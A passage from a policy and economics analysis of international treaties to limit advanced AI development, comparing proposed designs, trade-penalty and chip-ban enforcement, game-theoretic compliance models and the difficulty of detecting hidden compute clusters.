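The restriction in the last row could greatly increase the pressure on non-members. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. A non-member might therefore need permission to buy parts for much of its electronics industry, whereas under Belfield's plan it would lose only the best AI chips.

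Non-members could still rent AI chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut off rentals and access to AI models if this proved too generous.

A council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also act against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development above the limits would count as an attempt, so nobody would have to prove intent.

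Under the draft, except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Ordinary sanctions therefore have a smaller role than in the other two designs. Sanctions on Iran took years to produce a deal, but a large training run takes months, so a government in a hurry might finish one before sanctions had much effect.

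The council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for complaints against council members. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could therefore each block a finding against themselves, much as permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. Either could still act alone against the other, subject to a later review. Members would promise not to retaliate against proportionate action, but neither country seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its data centres. Their compliance with the treaty would depend mainly on each country's fear of what the other might do.

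Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The designs compared

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is penalised | States with inadequate AI regulation | States that the agency has not found compliant | Non-members, and members that break the rules |
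| What members withhold | Their markets for products that depend on the state's AI; chips and other AI inputs | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other advanced chips without permission; wider trade under sanctions |
| Who decides | A certifying body, with national laws applying the bans | An international agency, with exporting states applying the ban | The United States and China jointly; any member in the case of sanctions or force |
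| What triggers it | Failure to obtain or keep a certificate | Failure to meet the safeguards | Staying out, exceeding the limits or trying to build superintelligence |
| Force as a last resort | No | No | Yes |

### Can members trace AI in a product?

A customs officer can identify a crate of chips but cannot tell whether a car's designers used a banned AI model. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs and gave up on banning them. Products made with the help of AI would be even harder to identify, since a company can use a model for accounting, design or customer service without leaving any trace in the products it sells.

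Trager and colleagues point to certified timber as a precedent. Auditors cannot tell sustainably harvested wood from other wood by looking at it, so they follow the wood through a chain of certified companies. Developers could similarly mark digital files with their origin. But AI use would be harder to trace, because an office worker may consult an AI model hundreds of times a day, while a sawmill handles a limited number of deliveries. A ban on AI services from uncertified states looks workable, but extending it to every product those services helped to make does not, at least with present methods.

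The narrower ban would also be easier to defend legally. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law permits both their import and export restrictions under its exceptions for health, safety and security. They add that a separate WTO agreement on technical barriers lets countries set safety requirements and relies heavily on international standards. A certificate open to every state on equal terms would fit the Shrimp–Turtle rulings. The argument is weaker for goods merely made with the help of AI, and Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" extend to production methods.

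### Would poor states pay the price?

Poor states may lack the staff to license AI companies and inspect data centres, and could lose trade for that reason alone. Trager and colleagues describe the import rule in two different ways, and the number of states at risk depends on which one is adopted. In one passage, the rule applies to AI from uncertified states, so a clothing exporter in an uncertified country could avoid the ban by using a certified country's AI. In another, every state in the supply chain of an AI product must have a certificate, which could shut out a country that only labelled data or assembled servers.

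The main solution proposed for governments without their own technical agency is to have the international organization inspect companies for any government that asks. The government would still have to impose penalties itself. This would help, and offering help before punishment has worked reasonably well under the Montreal Protocol. But it would also create an awkward inequality, since rich states could keep international inspectors away from their companies while poor states let them in.

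The chip-based designs would do less harm to countries with no plans for large data centres. They would matter more to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Belfield expects these two to object because they import many advanced chips but lack strict AI rules. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, members could keep using existing AI, but most would have little say because the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and the amendments would apply to everyone.

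### What if a member leaves with its chips?

Rewarding states with chips gives them the means to break the agreement later, much as the reactor Canada supplied helped India make its first nuclear device.

Belfield argues that stockpiling chips would not help for long, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Suppose a member buys 100,000 chips a year and each stays useful for four years, so it has 400,000 useful chips at any time. If it leaves and the other members stop selling to it, it still has 300,000 useful chips after one year and 200,000 after two. Two years may be long enough to train a dangerous model. If it had also bought the equipment to make 100,000 chips a year, it could maintain its supply of 400,000 useful chips indefinitely.

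This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking equipment even among members. The council would consider the risk that a buyer will leave the agreement, and it could limit the world's annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

A government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer stronger options that they left out of the draft. Members could place important data centres in third countries, install switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. Renewable licences would change the penalty most, because members could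 immediately withdraw the use of chips they had already sold.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for pausing AI development that includes export controls, production limits, chip licences and automatic shutdown. But they say some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use. Older chips would lack them, and a capable state might learn to disable them. A state would also be reluctant to build its economy on chips that a rival could switch off.

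### Where governments stood in late 2026

Diplomacy in autumn 2026 was far more modest than any of these proposals. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither government is known to have accepted a limit on AI development or a trade penalty for exceeding one.

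On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It also applies to companies, so other states cannot join it and it gives them no reason to change their own rules.

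Some AI companies have proposed safeguards or coordination, but none of their proposals is known to include a trade penalty. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

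The new channel between Washington and Beijing resembles an early step in the plan that Scher and colleagues describe. They would begin with hotlines, joint declarations and other measures to build trust between the two countries, and introduce the full treaty, with its limits on trade, later.

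## Whether the conditions hold for AI development

An AI agreement backed by trade penalties would make a government choose between its trade and a faster AI programme. The government will keep the agreement if

qL ≥ pV − D.

L is what the lost trade would cost a state that broke the agreement, and q is the chance that other states would see the breach in time to act. V is the value the state puts on winning an AI race, p is its chance of winning by breaking the agreement, and D is the harm it expects to do itself by building the technology, for instance by losing control of it. L, V and D are shares of the state's national income over the same period, say ten years.

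Nobody has measured V or p, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose L is 5 per cent, q is 0.8, V is 50 per cent and p is 0.1. The expected penalty (qL) is then 4 per cent of income and the expected prize (pV) is 5 per cent, so a government that sees no danger in the technology breaks the agreement. If the government expects its own project to cause it harm worth 2 per cent of income, the expected prize falls to 3 per cent and it complies.

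Because V is so large, small changes in p matter a great deal. If p rises from 10 to 15 per cent, L has to rise by about 3 percentage points to compensate. A ban on chip sales can lower p. If it halves p to 5 per cent, it reduces the expected prize by 2.5, whatever it does to the target's economy. The delay a chip ban causes may therefore matter more than the income it costs.

Trade penalties look better suited to deterring violations when there is less to gain. If breaking the agreement offered a 30 per cent chance of a commercial lead worth 10 per cent of income, the expected gain would be 3 per cent of income. A trade loss of 5 per cent of income would then be enough to deter a violation, even if the country did not fear the technology.

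D includes only the harm a government avoids by complying. If the government thinks a rival will build the same system anyway, its own restraint does little to make it safer, so D shrinks towards zero.

### What a break in trade would cost

By most estimates, 5 per cent is a heavy loss. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026) simulates a split between a Western bloc and an Eastern bloc of China, Russia, Belarus and Hong Kong, while other countries stay neutral. If non-tariff barriers made trade between the blocs 20 per cent more expensive, China would lose about 1 per cent of its consumption and the United States 0.25 per cent. Losing all foreign trade would cost the United States 3.2 per cent and China 3.9 per cent.

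Other models give higher figures. Serfaty and Stumpner cite work by Baqaee and Farhi in which the United States gains as much as 13 per cent from trade, because firms find it hard to replace particular inputs. MoneyWeek's *What will the unravelling of US-China trade mean for the economy?* reports an IMF projection that a full split between the Chinese and Western economies would cut world output by 7 per cent in the longer term. At the low end, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated in 2021 that 25 per cent tariffs on all US-China trade would cost the United States $190 billion a year by 2025, less than 1 per cent of its output.

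The table applies some of these estimates to the example, with V at 50 per cent, p at 0.1 and q at 0.8. The last column shows how much harm a government would have to expect from its own project before it would comply.

| Trade lost | L | qL | Harm needed (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: trade with the West costs 20% more | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| United States: all foreign trade | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
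| China: all foreign trade | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| United States: all foreign trade, highest estimate | 13% | 10.4% | None |

By Serfaty and Stumpner's figures, even losing all trade would not deter either country unless it also feared the AI it was building. But their model describes an economy that has already adjusted, and the early losses would be larger. *What If?* (2023), a study of a sudden break in trade between Germany and China, finds that Germany's loss would fall to about 2 per cent over three years and 1.5 per cent in the long run, as firms found other suppliers and customers.

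Countries are already adapting in this way. Bonadio et al. (2025) find that as trade between rival blocs became more expensive, trade within each bloc became cheaper. They estimate that the combined effect raised real income in the median country by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. A state with friendly trading partners could therefore recover part of what it lost to sanctions.

### Would leaders who fear the technology need a penalty?

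If D were larger than pV, no penalty would be necessary. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is true of artificial superintelligence. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. If both are true, the paper argues, a race is extremely dangerous even for the leading country.

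Their argument has three steps. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres or steal its models before the project was finished. If the leader got past that stage, its system would probably have improved very fast, since slower progress would have let others keep up or intervene. That would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If control succeeded, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own country's institutions.

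Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did. They call this a trust dilemma, which is a kind of coordination game, and illustrate it with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, A races only if it expects B to race. With these payoffs, A does better by holding back as long as it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that B will too. An agreement could therefore work with inspections that are far from perfect, and Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce it.

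That result depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. If being at a rival's mercy is worth −20, as in the weapons example above, instead of 0, A needs to be about 72 per cent sure that B will hold back too. Leaders who put survival first might well consider the outcome that bad.

Leaders may also disagree about the danger, and one confident government is enough to start a race. Suppose B is confident that it can control the system, and values racing alone at 12 instead of 2. B then races no matter what A does, and A, knowing this, races too, even though it would have preferred to avoid a race.

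In an example from Katzke and Futerman, whether an agreement would stop the United States from building superintelligence depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if an agreement reduced the second risk below 10 per cent. But if it put the risk of losing control at only 1 per cent, the agreement would have to make it almost certain that China was complying, which would require better inspections.

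There is no sign yet of the common view that the argument needs. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for building the means to halt AI development worldwide but acknowledge that there may be no consensus that a halt is needed. Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI does not suggest that he thinks racing is worse than holding back.

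Governments may also have reasons to hide their fears. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models disputes between two countries that could end in war. The country that admits it has more to lose must make concessions, so each is tempted to understate its losses, and negotiations can fail even though both would prefer peace. Similarly, a government that admitted it was frightened of AI might have to accept a worse deal, but if it hid its fear, its rival would have less reason to expect it to hold back.

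A penalty is most useful when a government is only slightly tempted to race alone. If B values racing alone at 12 and mutual restraint at 10, any penalty above 2 for racing alone restores the coordination game. If B believes its survival is at stake, the penalty would probably be too small to matter. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs in that case.

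### Two powers first

An agreement on advanced AI has to start with the United States and China, and the linked game has a simple form for two countries. With N = 2, Barrett and Dannenberg's formula puts the tipping point at

k = 1/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

If the two countries' trade with each other is worth more than the gain from free riding, this lies between one half and one, so each joins only if the other does. Suppose α = 5, β = 3 and b − c = 4. A country that joins gives up the gain of 2 from free riding. If it joins second, it keeps trade worth 4, but if it joins alone, it starts a trade war and loses another 4. If trade between them were worth only 1, neither would join, whatever the other did.

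A minimum participation clause that requires both signatures removes the risk of going first, and it is more credible than a unanimity rule among ten states because neither country would want to go ahead without the other. In the example, a country that contributes to the public good alone gets 3, compared with 5 if the treaty collapses, so a country that refuses to sign knows the treaty will collapse. If both join, each gets 6. Once the treaty is in force, though, a member could get 8 by cheating while the other still complied. For two great powers, then, compliance may be harder to enforce than participation.

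Other states would decide whether to join by comparing their trade with members to their trade with outsiders. Suppose a country's foreign trade is worth 10 to it and it gains 2 by free riding. If outsiders retaliate against members' tariffs, the country joins only if members account for at least 60 per cent of its trade. Mexico would pass that threshold at once because it trades so much with the United States. Many European countries trade mainly with one another, so they might wait until the European Union joined as a whole. A treaty that withheld only AI chips would be easier to start, because most outsiders have no chips to withhold in return.

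Serfaty and Stumpner simulated a similar process for rival blocs. When they forced neutral countries to choose a side, Mexico and Morocco were among the first to join the bloc led by the United States, and every neutral country had joined after eight rounds. A bloc that contained both the United States and China should attract others even faster.

But the two countries may not stay on the same side. If one breaks the agreement and the other cuts off trade, countries that join neither side can profit by supplying both. In Serfaty and Stumpner's model, a 20 per cent rise in trade costs between the blocs makes Vietnam about 0.6 per cent better off and Mexico 0.1 per cent. In the simpler three-economy model in *The Economics of Decoupling* (Gros, 2025), the rest of the world always gains when the United States and China stop importing from each other. Trager and colleagues' rule is meant to remove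 this temptation by taking certificates away from members that keep trading with an offender. To comply, other states would have to give up a profit, and many would also lose one of their largest markets.

### Who could punish the United States or China?

The United States can do a lot of damage to Chinese exporters. *A Quantitative Analysis of the US–China Trade Tension* (Ning, Qin and Ma, 2025) simulates a 30 per cent increase in American tariffs on Chinese goods. In the simulation, China's exports to the United States fall by 59.1 per cent for goods used in production and 52.7 per cent for final goods. But the loss to China as a whole is much smaller than the fall in exports, because firms sell elsewhere and workers change jobs. To bring China's loss close to 4 per cent, the United States would need Europe, Japan, South Korea and most of China's other customers to join in.

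It is harder to see who would punish the United States. China could stop exporting rare earths, which helped make Washington back down in 2025. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could do more to slow an American AI project by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment. But South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection, and all three sell to American customers. They would risk both by enforcing a treaty against their most important ally. The shipping vote showed that governments can give in when the United States threatens them.

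Each power would therefore keep to an agreement mainly because of how the other might respond to cheating, which could include resuming its own AI programme. That threat is credible because neither would want to hold back alone. If both governments fear a race as much as Katzke and Futerman think they should, they would also see that response as worse than losing trade.

Trade gives each power some additional leverage, but each is trying to depend less on the other. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a tariff that makes the United States less dependent on China improves its bargaining position but also reduces the losses from a war, so each side has less reason to show restraint. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because a state that has already given up most of its trade with a rival has little trade left to lose by provoking it.

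### Which breaches others could see

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of limits on AI computing into three tasks for inspectors: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the first two feasible with today's technology. In the worst case, members could cut the power to a monitored data centre. They could also halt chip production, because so few factories make the essential parts.

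Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as clusters get smaller. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for the size of the building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

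How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ calculations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷. The times below are based on the earlier figure of two years for 16 H100s to reach the lower limit, and assume the chips lose no efficiency when working together.

| H100 chips | Can others find the cluster? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
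|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless its owner hides it very well | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually, if its owner does not hide it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Hardly at all from outside | 4 months | 320 years |

Under the lower limit, a state could finish a banned training run in a container before anyone noticed. Under the higher limit, a banned run would need a cluster that satellites have a good chance of finding, but states could legally train much more powerful models.

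Better algorithms gradually erode this advantage, because developers need fewer calculations to train an equally capable model. If the number needed halved every year, a dangerous model that takes three years to train on 10,000 chips today could be trained on the same chips in about five months by the end of those three years. Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, and a government could develop one in a small research group without breaking any limit on chips. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover smaller and smaller clusters.

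Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If a state were actively hiding chips, they could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. But their estimate that satellites can find a cluster of 10,000 chips rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

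Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection, because they expect a superintelligence project to need data centres so large that rivals could hardly miss them. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power. They also cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections that show whether a state is complying also reveal secrets that would help an attacker. A state could reduce this risk by keeping its training clusters away from its military computers.

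Members may also detect a violation but fail to agree on punishing it. If they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one but only a 50 per cent chance of then agreeing to punish it, q is 0.4. In the original example, the expected penalty falls from 4 per cent of income to 2 per cent, and even the government that expected its own project to cause harm worth 2 per cent of income would break the agreement.

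### A penalty that comes too late

The 5 per cent loss in the example assumes that the sanctions last for the full ten years. Suppose instead that the AI project succeeds or fails within a year of the sanctions starting. If it succeeds, the state may be so powerful that other countries have to trade with it again. If it fails, the state gives up and the other countries lift the sanctions. Either way, the state loses 5 per cent of its income for one year out of ten, or 0.5 per cent over the whole period. The expected penalty falls from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which is far too little to matter.

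Members could announce that they would keep the sanctions in place for ten years after a failed attempt. The expected penalty would then be about 3.6 per cent, because failure is much more likely than success. But a government that faced ten years of sanctions whether or not it stopped would have no reason to stop once it had started, and members would bear their own trade losses for just as long.

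Sanctions can hurt quickly, because a sudden break in trade is most damaging at the start. Enforcement is still slow because countries have to notice the breach, agree on a response and wait for the government to give in, which took about three years in Iran's case. A four-month training run would end long before then.

Stockpiled chips further delay the effect of a chip ban. If a state already has enough chips for a training run, the ban does not reduce p for that run. The ban starts to matter only when the state wants to train its next model or replace worn-out chips.

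A penalty also cannot reverse a violation once a government has trained a banned model. Inspectors can count centrifuges and watch workers dismantle them, but a trained model is a set of files, and a government can hide copies of it. The threat to resume the AI race has the same weakness, because it deters cheating only if the other side still has time to catch up.

Nobody knows how much time that would be. Barnett and Scher list as open research questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of ability. They also warn that governments may find it harder to see one another's projects if training no longer takes many thousands of advanced chips.

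Members would have more time if they imposed penalties for steps that come before a banned run, such as refusing to register chips, expelling inspectors or building an unmonitored chip factory. These steps are easier to see and take longer, and a government can still reverse them. But members would have to punish a state that might only be protecting its military secrets, and accept losses in their own trade before they knew whether it was building anything dangerous.
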